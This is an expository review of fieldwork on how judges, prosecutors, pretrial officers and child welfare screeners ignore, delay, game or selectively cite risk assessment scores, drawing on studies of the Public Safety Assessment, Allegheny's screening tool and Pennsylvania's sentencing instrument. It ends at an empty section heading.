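# How judges, prosecutors and caseworkers resist or repurpose risk scores: evidence from fieldwork in courts and child welfare agencies

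## What risk scores are and how fieldworkers study their use

A risk score is a number or category that estimates, based on past cases, how likely a person or family is to have a specific bad outcome. In criminal courts the outcome is usually a new arrest or a missed court date. In child welfare it is harm to a child, or a judge's order removing the child from home. A risk assessment tool is the questionnaire, formula or software that produces the score. American courts have used risk assessments since at least the 1930s, but for decades psychologists, social workers or probation officers made them using their own judgement. Statistical tools came later, and The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from a criminal justice news site, reports that nearly every state has adopted risk assessment in some form.

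Most of the public argument over risk scores concerns their accuracy and racial bias. Garrett and Monahan point out in *Judging Risk* that this argument has largely neglected how decision-makers use the scores in practice. This matters because a score rarely takes effect until an official reads it, decides whether to believe it, and acts. Fieldworkers (researchers who interview officials and watch them at work) have studied this process in courthouses and child welfare offices. They report many cases of staff who skip the score, put off using it, change the answers used to calculate it, or cite it only when it suits them.

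### From first contact to decision

When police in an American county arrest a man and bring him to jail, a judge must soon decide whether he goes home before trial, and on what conditions. Some counties use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures created in 2013. The *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* from APPR, an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, describes how it is used. A pretrial officer, a court or county employee who scores arrested people and reports to the judge before the release decision, first searches the local databases for nine facts. These cover the man's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, and his record of convictions, missed court dates and sentences to incarceration. The officer enters the facts and software calculates the scores, though in some places the software also pulls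 some or all of the facts from the records.

The software then prints a report with the scores, the answers used to calculate them and a suggested set of release conditions. The report goes to the judge and, in most places, to the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. The judge may follow the suggestion or make any other decision the law permits. Four states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) use this tool statewide, and APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists well over a hundred other counties and cities, some of which joined in 2026.

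Other tools add an interview about work, schooling or family. A judge can also see a score much later in a case, in the pre-sentence report on a convicted person's background, which the judge reads before passing sentence.

When a teacher in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, phones the child welfare hotline about a pupil who keeps arriving hungry and unwashed, a call screener decides whether anyone investigates. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the screening unit checks the details with the caller and against official records, adds any other members of the household, and looks up all the names in the county's data warehouse. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. Its model was built from nearly 77,000 earlier referrals and some 800 items of administrative data, so the screener doesn't have to fill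 in a questionnaire about the family's risk.

For some reports, the screener sees a label instead of a number. If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" and the software sets the decision to "investigate" by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the screen shows "low-risk protocol" and the default is to close the report. A supervisor can reverse either default. If the county opens an investigation, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score.

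Automated models like Allegheny's are less common than forms that workers fill in by hand. About two thirds of states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a set of such forms that workers complete from what they have learned about the household. The worker who assesses the family therefore also supplies the data for the score.

### How points become a score, a recommendation and a decision

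Many court tools produce a score by adding up points, which anyone could do on paper. To set the points, developers look at closed cases, identify the facts associated with a bad outcome, and give more points to the facts with a stronger link. For the Public Safety Assessment, researchers collected 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions and could use about half. The rest had incomplete data or involved defendants who had stayed in jail and so had no chance to miss court or be arrested again.

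An invented tool with four factors illustrates how a risk score works. The example defendant is 22, has another charge pending, has no convictions and missed one hearing last year.

| Factor | Points if true | This defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 at arrest | 2 | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 3 | 3 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Missed a court date in the past two years | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 7 |

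If 0 to 2 points means low risk, 3 to 5 moderate and 6 to 8 high, the defendant is high risk. But suppose he missed the hearing because he was in hospital, and the court simply set a new date. APPR's *How the PSA Works* defines a failure to appear as a missed hearing to which the court responded with a warrant or a similar order. Under a rule like that, he would lose the two points, and his total would drop from 7 to 5, which is moderate risk. Even when a tool uses only records, someone still has to read the file and decide what counts.

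The label "high" also needs careful interpretation because it ranks groups. If 30 of every 100 past defendants with six or more points were arrested again, the other 70 were not, and a judge cannot tell from the score which group the defendant in court will fall into. Real figures can be lower. For example, The Appeal notes that in the federal courts' five-level tool, fewer than 20 per cent of people at the highest level face a new charge while on release. Courts also use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, because they have no count of crimes. Similarly, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* refers to the likelihood of harm to a child, but the model predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

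Agencies turn risk scores into recommendations using a decision matrix, a table that gives a recommendation for each combination of risk level and charge or allegation type. In the invented county, a high-risk defendant accused of shoplifting might get "release with monthly check-ins", while a defendant with the same score accused of armed robbery might get "hold for a detention hearing". *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, a study of the tables in 29 Indiana counties, found that they gave the charge more weight than the risk level. Based on how often judges usually follow such tables, the study estimated that risk assessments would account for only 20 to 36 per cent of the variation in release decisions.

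The judge or supervisor makes the final decision. An override is a decision or recorded recommendation that departs from the tool's recommendation. A judge who releases the alleged robber has overridden the matrix, but may still believe the score, because a judge can accept that a man is high risk and still think jail is the wrong answer.

### Why agencies adopted tools that their staff may disregard

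In the courts, the tools arrived with the movement against cash bail, a system that keeps defendants in jail if they can't pay. Officials who wanted to end cash bail needed another way to decide whom to hold. Kentucky introduced the Public Safety Assessment in 2013 with the stated aim of holding fewer people before trial. Supporters also hoped that scoring all defendants the same way would make judges' decisions more consistent and less prejudiced.

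Child welfare agencies had a similar worry about consistency, and very little time. Allegheny's intake office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. Before 2016 the county expected its screeners to look through the records of everyone named in a report, and they could not get through them all. By the department's own account they sent investigators to almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. (The department ranks the cases by risk here, so the figures presuppose a measure of risk that a sceptical screener might not share.)

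The tools were introduced to discipline officials' judgement, but most agencies kept them advisory, so officials can still set them aside. This freedom to choose among permitted decisions is called discretion, and courts have treated it as a safeguard. When Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, challenged the use of a commercial risk score at his sentencing, the state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016, partly because the score was only one of many pieces of information.

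### Three older ideas about rules and the people under them

Scholars who study what officials do with this freedom draw on three works that predate the tools. One is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. A street-level bureaucrat is a public employee who deals directly with people and has discretion over their cases, such as a teacher, a police officer, a caseworker or a judge in a busy lower court. Lipsky argued that these employees have too many cases, too little time and conflicting goals, and that they cope by inventing routines and shortcuts. He argued that these routines together make up the policy the public experiences, even when it differs from what the legislature wrote.

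Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that schools, hospitals and public agencies often adopt formal procedures because the outside world regards them as modern and rational. The procedures bring legitimacy and money whether or not they improve the work. But general rules fit particular cases badly, and close inspection would put the misfit on record. Organisations therefore let daily work diverge from the official procedure and avoid checking it too closely, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. With risk scores, decoupling means a gap between what an agency officially says it does with a tool and what its staff do with it.

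The idea of foot-dragging as resistance comes from a study of a Malaysian rice village, *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), by the anthropologist and political scientist James Scott. He listed it among "the ordinary weapons of relatively powerless groups", along with false compliance and feigned ignorance. Scott illustrates false compliance with a pedestrian who is caught halfway across the road when the light changes and lifts his knees to look hurried without walking any faster. A later essay, *Everyday Forms of Resistance*, describes how villagers evaded a compulsory religious tithe on their harvest. Some never registered their fields, some under-reported their acreage or crop, and some handed over wet grain mixed with stones. Nobody held a protest, but the state received less than a fifth of what the law required.

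Judges are not powerless, but Scott noted that officials and landlords use the same weapons against policies they dislike. A harder problem is that Scott defines resistance partly by intention. A caseworker who leaves a risk form blank may be defying it. She may also be saving ten minutes for a visit, as Lipsky described, or working in the kind of office Meyer and Rowan described, where no manager ever wanted the form to matter. The blank form looks the same in all three cases, so a researcher needs evidence of the reason before calling it resistance.

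### Four practices

Four ways of handling a tool recur in the fieldwork, and the invented defendant with 7 points can illustrate them. Ignoring the score means giving it no weight, as a judge might after receiving the report. Foot-dragging means complying with a tool in form while delaying, skimping on or avoiding its real use. For example, an officer might complete the assessment only after the hearing is over, or tick the boxes without opening the file. Strategic data entry means choosing or changing answers to get a wanted score. An officer who thinks the young man should go home might decide that the missed hearing does not count, which lowers his score from 7 to 5. After-the-fact justification means citing or completing a score to support a decision already made on other grounds. A judge who has decided to hold the man because of the charge might then read "high risk" into the record.

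Researchers use different names for these practices. Angèle Christin, the sociologist who brought the idea of decoupling to algorithms in courts, writes in *Algorithms in practice* of "foot-dragging, gaming, and open critique". In a later comparison of police and courts, Brayne and Christin write of foot-dragging and "data obfuscation". They also argue that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation rather than remove it. The practices available to an official depend largely on the official's role between data collection and the final decision. A judge who receives a finished report can ignore it or quote it selectively, but cannot change the answers used to calculate the score. A pretrial officer can change those answers but does not make the final decision. A child protection worker who fills in the form and also recommends what should happen to the family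 can use all four practices.

### Counting agreement and watching work

Databases usually record overrides, and agencies count them. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed 61 per cent of the automatic flags to investigate between December 2016 and November 2018. In Santa Cruz County, California, judges agreed with 84 per cent of recommendations to detain and 47 per cent of recommendations to release, according to Human Rights Watch figures quoted in The Appeal.

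Such numbers can show patterns, like the lopsided one in Santa Cruz, that would be hard to see by observing a single courtroom. They show little about why people follow or override a score. The 61 per cent includes screeners whom the flag persuaded and screeners who would have sent an investigator anyway. The other 39 per cent may reflect a detail from the caller that no database held, distrust of the software, or a supervisor's habit. The count also misses strategic data entry. If the officer has already changed the 7 to a 5, a judge who then follows the matrix is counted as agreeing with the tool.

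Fieldworkers look for the reasons in several ways. In interviews, they ask officials how they use the score. The answers reveal motives and opinions but depend on memory and candour. In observation, researchers sit in the courtroom or office and note what people do, including things they would not think to mention, such as leaving a report in its folder. Shadowing means following one worker through the day and asking about each choice while it is fresh. Ethnography combines these methods in one place over weeks, months or years, long enough to compare what people say about a tool with what they do with it. The researcher's presence can change how people behave, since a caseworker may fill in the form more carefully than usual when watched.

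## Foot-dragging and altered data in the first court ethnographies

Angèle Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017) was one of the first studies of how court staff use risk scores, and it grew out of her research on journalists. Christin observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015. In 2015 she also began studying criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. According to the Stanford News article *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*, she interviewed judges, defence lawyers and probation officers as well as reporters and editors.

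In both newsrooms and courts, managers had introduced software to guide people who already considered themselves good at judging their material. The newsrooms had programs such as Chartbeat, which shows how many people visit an article, how long they stay and how often they share it. Managers put the software on every employee's computer and encouraged writers to follow their numbers. In some newsrooms the writers didn't use it, and a few avoided it on principle. One writer told Christin that looking at the figures was "kind of stressful".

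Many judges and prosecutors did not use the scores from their courts' risk assessment tools. Christin saw the same decoupling in both settings. Managers liked to describe their organisations as data-driven and modern, while the people under them found ways to limit the software's effect on their daily work.

The comparison helps rule out judicial independence, or something else peculiar to the law, as the reason judges ignored their scores. Journalists have no such protection and behaved similarly. But Chartbeat measures the writer's own work, so a writer has an obvious reason to find it stressful. A risk score rates the defendant, not the judge. To explain why court staff might feel threatened by a score about somebody else, Christin needed to look more closely at how courts are managed.

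### A court beside a police department

Christin worked with Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who had spent five years studying the Los Angeles Police Department. Brayne had interviewed police officers and civilian employees, shadowed data analysts and ridden along on patrols (Reshanov, 2020, *How Bias Sneaks into Big-Data Policing*). In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2020) compare this fieldwork with Christin's ethnography of a midsized criminal court where judges and prosecutors received pretrial risk scores.

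They asked how much predictive software had changed the work in each place, and whether its intended users embraced or contested it. Many earlier writers had assumed, usually without data, that police officers, prosecutors and judges simply followed its recommendations.

Brayne and Christin found that predictive software was widely but unevenly used. The police had programs that picked out people and places for attention. The court had digital case management systems and several risk assessment tools. Supporters in both places argued that the software was more rational and objective than gut feeling. Many professionals resented it, and some resisted it through foot-dragging and data obfuscation.

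### Foot-dragging by judges and prosecutors

Foot-dragging takes very little effort in a court. Staff calculate a score for each defendant, and it goes to the prosecutor and the judge with the other case papers, so the official procedure has been followed. The prosecutor then argues from the charge and the criminal record, and the judge hears both sides and decides, as they did before the court adopted the tool. Neither breaks a rule by ignoring the score, because it is advisory.

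In the court Brayne and Christin studied, legal professionals could keep their distance from the tools and ignore them without consequences. Police officers were under more direct pressure to use theirs. Brayne and Christin trace this difference, the most important in their comparison, to the two organisations' hierarchies and to how closely managers oversaw the work.

This explanation fits judges well, since a judge has no supervisor who can order a particular bail decision. It fits prosecutors less well, because they work under a chief who can set office policy and could presumably insist that they use the scores. If prosecutors also ignored the scores freely, their superiors may not have cared much whether anyone used them, which is the situation Meyer and Rowan described. In that case, "resistance" may be too strong a word for some of what Christin saw, because no one had seriously told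 the prosecutors to use the scores.

Foot-dragging also overlaps here with ignoring a score. Even when a judge leaves the report unread, the court complies in form, since it pays for the tool, employs people to complete the assessments and can truthfully report that every defendant receives a score. An outsider who counted completed assessments would conclude that the reform had worked.

### Changing the data

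The second form of resistance, data obfuscation, targets the information entered into the software. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, describes obfuscation in Brayne and Christin's sense as manipulating a system's data to make it useless. Unlike people who enter data strategically, those who obfuscate want the records to be too poor for anyone to rely on, whatever score comes out.

A court employee who has to record whether a defendant has a steady job might count a few days of casual work because the defendant seems likely to come back to court. That would be strategic data entry. If the employee instead entered "unknown" for every defendant, the scores would become less informative, and a manager would have trouble using them to check anyone's decisions. In both cases the form is complete, and the employee doesn't have to argue with a superior.

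Only the staff who handle the data have the opportunity to alter it, as a later study of Virginia pretrial officers shows. Tools like those Christin studied use criminal history, social and demographic facts, and other variables, and someone has to find, interpret and enter any that do not come straight from a database.

Brayne's police fieldwork includes an example of workers keeping information out of a system. On her first ride-along, according to Reshanov, Brayne was surprised to see an officer typing the car's location into a laptop by hand. Every car had an automatic locator, but all of them were switched off because the police union had resisted them. The locators had nothing to do with risk scores, but the episode shows that people who use data to watch others may object strongly when the same kind of technology is used to watch them. It also shows how resistance can become official,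 since the union had kept the locators off for everyone and no individual officer had to tamper with anything.

### The reasons people gave

Many court employees questioned the reliability of the tools, some of which came from for-profit companies. Companies often keep the code secret, so a judge may not be able to tell how much a given fact added to a score. A former prosecutor told Christin, "I'd prefer to look at actual behaviors", and added that the output was only as good as the input, and that the input was controversial.

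The objection to inputs has some force, since arrest counts, for example, partly reflect where the police chose to patrol. But a prosecutor who sets the score aside and reads the criminal record is using much of the same information. The remark makes better sense as an objection to other inputs a tool may use, such as a defendant's social circumstances, or to how a formula weighs them. It is also one former official's stated preference, and isn't direct evidence of how that person handled cases.

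Brayne and Christin put more weight on two fears they found among both police and legal professionals. One was deskilling, the fear that software would make their experience less valuable. A judge with twenty years on the bench is supposed to be good at telling which defendants will come back to court. If a form can do this in a few minutes, that experience seems to matter less, and the judge's claim to wide discretion seems weaker.

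The other was the fear of closer surveillance by managers, which explains how a score about a defendant can threaten a judge. Once a court stores its scores and decisions in a case management system, someone can compare them. Human Rights Watch's figures for judges in Santa Cruz County are one such comparison. Repeating the calculation for each judge would produce individual override rates. A manager or a newspaper could then use the tool's recommendations as a standard for evaluating judges, and ask why one judge departs from them twice as often as a colleague.

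This fear explains altered data better than it explains ignored scores. A judge who ignores the tool does not escape such a comparison and will probably look worse, because some decisions made without the score will contradict the recommendation. Poor data would offer more protection. Judges might still ignore a tool hoping it never becomes an accepted standard, but this motive is less direct and hard to distinguish from indifference.

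The contrast between the two workplaces also complicates the fear explanation. The police were under more pressure, yet legal professionals shared their fear of being monitored even though they could disregard the tools without penalty. Court staff may have worried about what managers might do later. Or fear may explain the resentment and lack of oversight the non-use, in which case even a judge with no strong feelings about the software would not have used it. Pruss challenges the fear explanation more directly, having found that Pennsylvania judges ignored a sentencing tool for reasons other than distrust or anxiety about automation.

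### Where the discretion goes

Brayne and Christin's main argument is that predictive tools displace discretion to less visible parts of an organisation. This also matters for accountability, since people cannot easily challenge a choice they cannot see.

At a bail hearing, for example, a judge who thinks a defendant unreliable and has no risk score must act on that opinion in front of the defence lawyer, who can dispute it. If the court uses a risk score, an employee may already have decided, before the hearing, whether an ambiguous entry in the file counts against the defendant. The score doesn't show that choice. It looks like the product of a formula, so the lawyer may not know there was a choice to dispute. The more weight the judge gives the score, the more the employee's choice matters.

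Part of the evidence for the argument is data obfuscation, which shows that people were using judgement at a stage that was supposed to be mechanical. In Los Angeles, which Brayne studied, the police ranked "chronic offenders" with points, for example, under a programme that the department has since ended. According to Reshanov, known gang affiliation and an earlier arrest with a handgun were worth five points each, and each recorded contact with the police was worth one. The people at the top of the list were then more likely to be stopped, and so to collect further points.

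Suppose two men each start with five points. If patrol officers stop one of them four times and the other once, their totals rise to nine and six. The three-point difference reflects the officers' discretion over whom to stop, as well as anything the men did, but a colleague who reads the list sees only that one man ranks higher.

Something similar can happen between organisations. When a court's tool counts previous arrests, patrol officers' decisions affect the score a judge sees years later. This is one reason to study police and courts together, as Brayne and Christin did, and it helps explain their concern about inequality. If officers stop people more often in some neighbourhoods than in others, a later score can bring that pattern into a bail hearing while appearing neutral.

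The argument is weaker for the court than for the police. Discretion can move from the judge to the person who enters the data only if the score influences the judge, and Brayne and Christin found that legal professionals could ignore the scores. When a judge did so, the decision remained with the judge, and how the data had been entered made little difference to the defendant. The court evidence therefore fits a more modest claim, that the tool gave discretion to the people who entered the data without taking much away from judges.

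Showing that discretion moved would also require comparing the same court before and after it adopted a risk assessment tool, with some way of telling how much each person's judgement affected the result. Court staff were already choosing what to put in a file and what to leave out before the tools arrived, and those choices were no more visible to the public then. Brayne and Christin's fieldwork establishes the narrower point that officials kept exercising judgement around the software, including judgement about the data it used.

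## Pennsylvania judges who ignored a sentencing tool

Pennsylvania judges never see their state's risk score when they sentence convicted defendants, unlike the judges Brayne and Christin studied, who received scores and could set them aside. The Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument has automatically scored many of these defendants since July 2020, but the judge gets only a short note suggesting whether to seek more information. Dasha Pruss, then at the University of Pittsburgh, interviewed judges about the tool and found that nearly all of them ignored it. She attributes this mainly to the tool's design and the courts' routines.

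### From 18 points to a note on a form

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, a state agency that also writes the sentencing guidelines, built the tool from the records of 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, according to the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology*. The score is based on seven factors that predicted a new offence within three years: age, sex, number of earlier convictions, types of earlier offence, type of current offence, multiple current convictions, and any juvenile record. The software takes these from court records and the guideline form that courts already prepare for each sentencing, so nobody has to interview the defendant.

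The total runs from 0 to 18. The Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions* divide it into three bands.

| Band | Points | Share of offenders | Note on the judge's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0 to 4 | about 18% | "Additional Information" |
| Typical risk | 5 to 11 | about 78% | "NA" |
| High risk | 12 to 18 | about 4% | "Additional Information" |

A 20-year-old man convicted of burglary, for example, gets five points for being under 21 and one for being male. If the burglary, his earlier convictions and a juvenile record add six more (the six is invented, but the other points are real), his total is 12. That makes him high risk, and his form shows "Additional Information". With 11 points he would be a typical risk, and the form would show "NA".

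Now take a woman of 55 who has pleaded guilty to a first theft. She gets no points for age or sex, and if the theft adds two she is low risk. Her form carries the same words as the burglar's, and the judge has to work out from the rest of the file why the software picked her out. (A defendant under 21 can never be low risk, because the five points for age are already too many.)

The note suggests that the judge obtain more information, usually a pre-sentence report, but makes no recommendation about the sentence. The Commission hoped that these reports would help judges find candidates for alternative sentences, such as treatment or supervision in the community. It had found that judges ordered the reports in fewer than a third of cases, and that rates varied widely between counties.

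The tool could change a sentence only if the judge noticed the note, ordered a report they would not otherwise have ordered, learned something new from it and sentenced differently as a result. The tool also leaves out cases where drink-driving is the most serious offence or the two sides have already agreed on a sentence.

### How the hearings changed the tool

A 2010 state law required the Commission to produce a risk assessment tool for sentencing. The stated aims were fairer sentences and fewer people in state prisons, according to WITF's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019). The Commission published five proposals between 2015 and 2019 and held 19 public hearings on them.

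The earlier versions would have given judges much more information. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018) describes a tool with ten scales. Nine estimated the general risk of reoffending for offences of different seriousness, and the tenth estimated the risk of a crime against a person. Judges would have had to consider a summary for each defendant, showing the risk category and how often people with similar scores had reoffended. A new arrest counted as reoffending even if no conviction followed.

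Between 2017 and 2019 the Commission received more than 100 submissions, most of them hostile. Civil liberties groups, academics and local organisations argued that the tool would carry the racial bias of policing into sentencing. County probation chiefs objected that their staff, who prepare many of the reports, were already overworked. Some critics wrote several times. The AI Now Institute's *Revisions to the Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) followed comments that the institute had submitted in June and November 2018 with a law centre at New York University.

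The Commission made concessions gradually. It dropped the defendant's county from the formula because many critics saw it as a proxy for race. It also stopped counting arrests that did not lead to a conviction. In *Pennsylvania’s Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, the legal researcher Asli Bashir praises the openness of this process but still thinks it is wrong to use predictions of future crime in sentencing.

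A review by master's students at Carnegie Mellon University led to further cuts. In the analysis that they and the Commission discussed, 22,914 people fell on the high-risk side of the scale, and 10,967 of them, or 48 per cent, had not reoffended. The students advised the Commission to use only the low-risk category. The Commission replied that 11,947 of the 15,454 people who did reoffend, or 77 per cent, had been on the high-risk side. Both figures are correct, but a judge with one flagged defendant in court needs the first, because it shows how often the label is wrong. (The calculation split everyone into two groups and had no middle band.)

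In its *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019), the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing kept the high-risk category but raised its threshold from 10 points to 12, which reduced the high-risk group from about 16 per cent of offenders to under 5 per cent. The Commission also dropped the scale for crimes against a person. Such crimes were so rare among the people it had followed that most high-risk predictions were wrong.

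The Commission hid the score from judges at the suggestion of the Pennsylvania Bar Association. The association's delegates voted unanimously against the tool, but added that if its purpose was to get judges more reports, the judges did not need to see the risk assessment. The Commission agreed and removed both the summary and the risk labels.

One more change weakened the tool before its adoption later in 2019. The July draft had recommended a report on the defendant's risk, needs and likely response to treatment. The final version recommended only "additional information", which could be an ordinary pre-sentence report, although the Commission had found that those reports rarely covered needs or treatment. The Commission had expected the tool to flag about 9,750 cases a year, but county probation departments received no extra money to prepare the reports.

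### Fifteen judges in five counties

Pruss approached 86 judges, and 15 agreed to an interview. Five sat in Philadelphia, four in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, and two each in Dauphin, Delaware and York counties. The interviews lasted between half an hour and two hours. Pruss also interviewed three probation officers and four current or former members of the Commission's staff. She gives the total as 23, but these groups add up to 22. Two consultants from the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, one of whom had been in prison, helped her decide what to ask. Pruss discloses that she regularly supports campaigns against this kind of technology.

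Only two of the 15 judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall it ever affecting their decision to order a report. Many of the others barely knew about it. One judge didn't believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. Several asked Pruss to show them where the note appeared on the guideline form, which one judge called "the world's least user-friendly form".

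All but two of the judges misunderstood some aspect of the tool. Some thought that it displayed a risk score, or that they had to do something to generate the assessment. The first mistake was easy to make. Bashir's essay also describes the tool as showing judges the defendant's risk classification, a feature that was dropped before the tool took effect.

The 15 judges who volunteered, out of 86, are a small and self-selected group, but the selection probably strengthens the finding. Judges interested in risk assessment are more likely to agree to an interview about it, and some judges told Pruss they were declining because they knew nothing about the tool. The other 71 therefore probably used it no more than those interviewed did. Judges with a grievance might also have been keen to talk, but a judge who had never noticed the note is unlikely to have had one.

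Pruss relied on what judges told her, since she did not follow cases through sentencing. Judges have reasons to answer inaccurately, but a judge who wanted to look diligent would claim to use a tool that the rules require, not say they ignored it. Several were ashamed to admit on the record how little they knew about the tool, which makes the admission easier to believe.

### Why the judges left the note alone

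The most common reason judges ignored the note was that it was no use to them. They had settled habits about pre-sentence reports, and none wanted to change. Some ordered a report in every case that went to trial, some only in serious cases, and some almost never. The note adds nothing for a judge who always orders a report, and a judge who almost never orders one has usually decided that the reports are not worth the wait.

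Nearly half the judges saw little value in the reports themselves. In many counties, including Philadelphia and Allegheny, a judge could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. In some other counties, the reports already contained the results of a more detailed risk assessment tool. One judge, a self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment, liked the Commission's tool but preferred the county's own, calling it "shinier and faster".

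More than half of the judges wanted other kinds of information, such as which sentences reduce reoffending. One wanted to see how the Commission had calculated the risk ("Show me the math"), and another would have preferred the words "high", "moderate" or "low". The Commission had removed that sort of information to satisfy its critics.

Many judges also said they didn't use the tool because they were unfamiliar with it, and often added that it was useless. One had not known how the recommendation would arrive: "A news blog? A winter weather alert?" The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* had provided for six months of training from January 2020, but the Commission's staff told Pruss that the pandemic had derailed their information campaign. Judicial training had other weaknesses. One judge mentioned during an interview that an online training session was running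 in the background on the same computer.

Objections to risk assessment in general usually came third. About half the judges worried about losing sight of the individual. One objected to a formula that "takes away my ability to see the humanity" of defendants. This would be a strong objection to a tool that recommended sentences, but the note was a suggestion to find out more about the defendant. Some judges may have been objecting to what they imagined the tool did, or to risk assessment itself.

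Others raised racial bias. They pointed out, for example, that a scale that gives points for youth can disadvantage groups whom the police stop at a younger age. Judges disagreed about this, and one thought the tools, though biased, were still better than individuals.

Judges also took pride in their discretion. Within seconds of starting the interview, one with more than ten years on the bench told Pruss that they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot." Several judges thought a tool might help less experienced colleagues. Nine said, without prompting, that judges dislike being told what to do, though none of the nine included themselves.

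Some judges also feared delay. A report can take 60 days or longer, and some defendants spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep anyone there for another eight weeks because of a computer program. The concern is greatest for low-risk defendants, who often face short sentences. They make up most of the people the tool flags, outnumbering high-risk offenders by more than four to one in the Commission's figures. Another judge thought the note might mean the defendant was dangerous. If the cases in court resemble the Commission's sample, that guess would be wrong about four times in five.

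Probation officers also worried about delay and their own workload. One had feared "a flood of cases", but it never came because judges did not order the reports.

### Does the organisational explanation hold?

Pruss argues that judges didn't use the tool mainly because of county habits about pre-sentence reports, changes the Commission made under pressure, and poor communication with judges. She considers these organisational causes more important than distrust and fear of deskilling, though she thinks those were real too. Her best evidence comes from four judges who actively supported other risk assessment tools or the Commission's other work. They didn't distrust scores in general, but only one regularly consulted this tool.

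Most of the judges also said they followed the state's sentencing guidelines, which limit their discretion much more than an optional note does. If they ignored the tool mainly to protect their discretion, they should have resented the guidelines more than the tool, as a few did, particularly in Philadelphia. Pruss also found no one using the tool to monitor judges. The 2019 draft would have made judges record whether they had received and considered a recommended report, and sent their answers to the Commission, which would have made it possible to compare judges. But judges who did not know where the note was can hardly have ignored it for fear of being compared.

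Pruss's ranking of the reasons is less secure. She treats distrust as secondary partly because judges raised it later in the interview, after she began asking about other concerns. But her list of questions put the judge's experience of the tool before general opinions of risk assessment, so the order of the answers partly reflects the order of the questions. Pride is also hard to measure in interviews. Seven judges described their own sentencing as better than their colleagues', and people who feel that way may well call a tool "useless" when they mean they don't need advice.

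Public hostility, much of it based on distrust, had earlier led the Commission to remove the scores and settle for a note about reports. The organisational and distrust explanations therefore overlap, because distrust outside the courts helped produce a tool that judges had no use for.

Even so, Pruss's account explains the judges' behaviour better. A judge who trusted the score completely would still have had little reason to order a report that repeated what the defendant could say in court. A better report might have given judges a reason, but nobody has tested this, because Pennsylvania did not try the tool with new, well-funded reports. Comparing counties with good and poor reports would help, but two judges from each of the three smaller counties are too few for that comparison.

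The explanation may not apply to courts like the one Brayne and Christin studied, where judges ignored actual scores. Pruss found some support for their argument that discretion moves elsewhere in an organisation. In counties whose pre-sentence reports include the more detailed tool, judges told her that probation officers had great freedom in preparing those reports, and in one county the officer also recommended a sentence. A judge who ignores one risk score may therefore still depend on the choices of whoever prepares another, although the officers' freedom had nothing to do with the Commission's note.

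The word "resistance" in Pruss's title fits only some of these judges. A judge who reads the note and rejects it on principle is resisting in Scott's sense, but one who has never noticed the note is not.

In 2021 the Commission's staff also compared how often judges ordered pre-sentence reports before and after the tool was introduced and, as Pruss reports, found no corresponding change. The Commission receives sentencing forms from across the state, so its comparison covers more courts than Pruss's interviews with judges in five counties. But the tool was introduced early in the pandemic, when courts were not working normally, so the staff could have missed a small effect. With that reservation, the data support Pruss's finding that the tool had little influence. They do not show whether her explanation or another is correct, because the number of reports would stay the same whether judges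 found the tool useless, did not know about it, distrusted it or were too proud to use it.

The data show that practice was far from official expectations. The Carnegie Mellon review had projected that counties would order reports at more consistent rates, because it assumed that judges would order a report whenever the tool flagged a defendant. The students tested the formula's accuracy and fairness in detail but did not ask judges whether they wanted more reports.

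### An unused tool that remains in force

Pruss goes further and argues that states should abolish risk assessment tools of this kind. Pennsylvania spent nearly a decade and a good deal of public money on its version, and she thinks the result gives a false impression of action against mass incarceration. In her view, even an otherwise harmless tool does harm if it lets a legislature claim to have dealt with the problem. Some activists who had fought the tool were more satisfied with the outcome. The Philadelphia organiser Hannah Sassaman called the adopted version "considerably less damaging" than earlier ones.

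The cost argument is convincing for Pennsylvania, where the tool could hardly be worth its expense if judges did not use it. It is a weaker argument against risk assessment in general, because this tool was unusually far removed from the decision it was meant to influence. Pruss relies on studies from other states for the wider claim.

In *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, Goldrosen and Strange (2025) use public testimony about Pennsylvania's tool to examine why so many people refused to accept it as legitimate. They identify concerns about fair procedure, racial bias, sex discrimination and individual justice, and advise policymakers to take public input seriously, publish their methods and build in procedural checks. Pennsylvania had already done much of this, holding 19 hearings and revising the tool repeatedly. Its experience suggests that consultation can make a tool less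 objectionable to the public without making it useful to judges, especially when nobody finds out what judges need.

The Pennsylvania Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument* still required the tool in 2026. State rules also require the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to revalidate the tool every three years, and the Commission's *Reports and Publications* page lists a revalidation study. Revalidation normally means checking that a score still predicts reoffending, so a tool can pass even if no judge reads its note.

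## Bail judges who cite the score when it supports their decision

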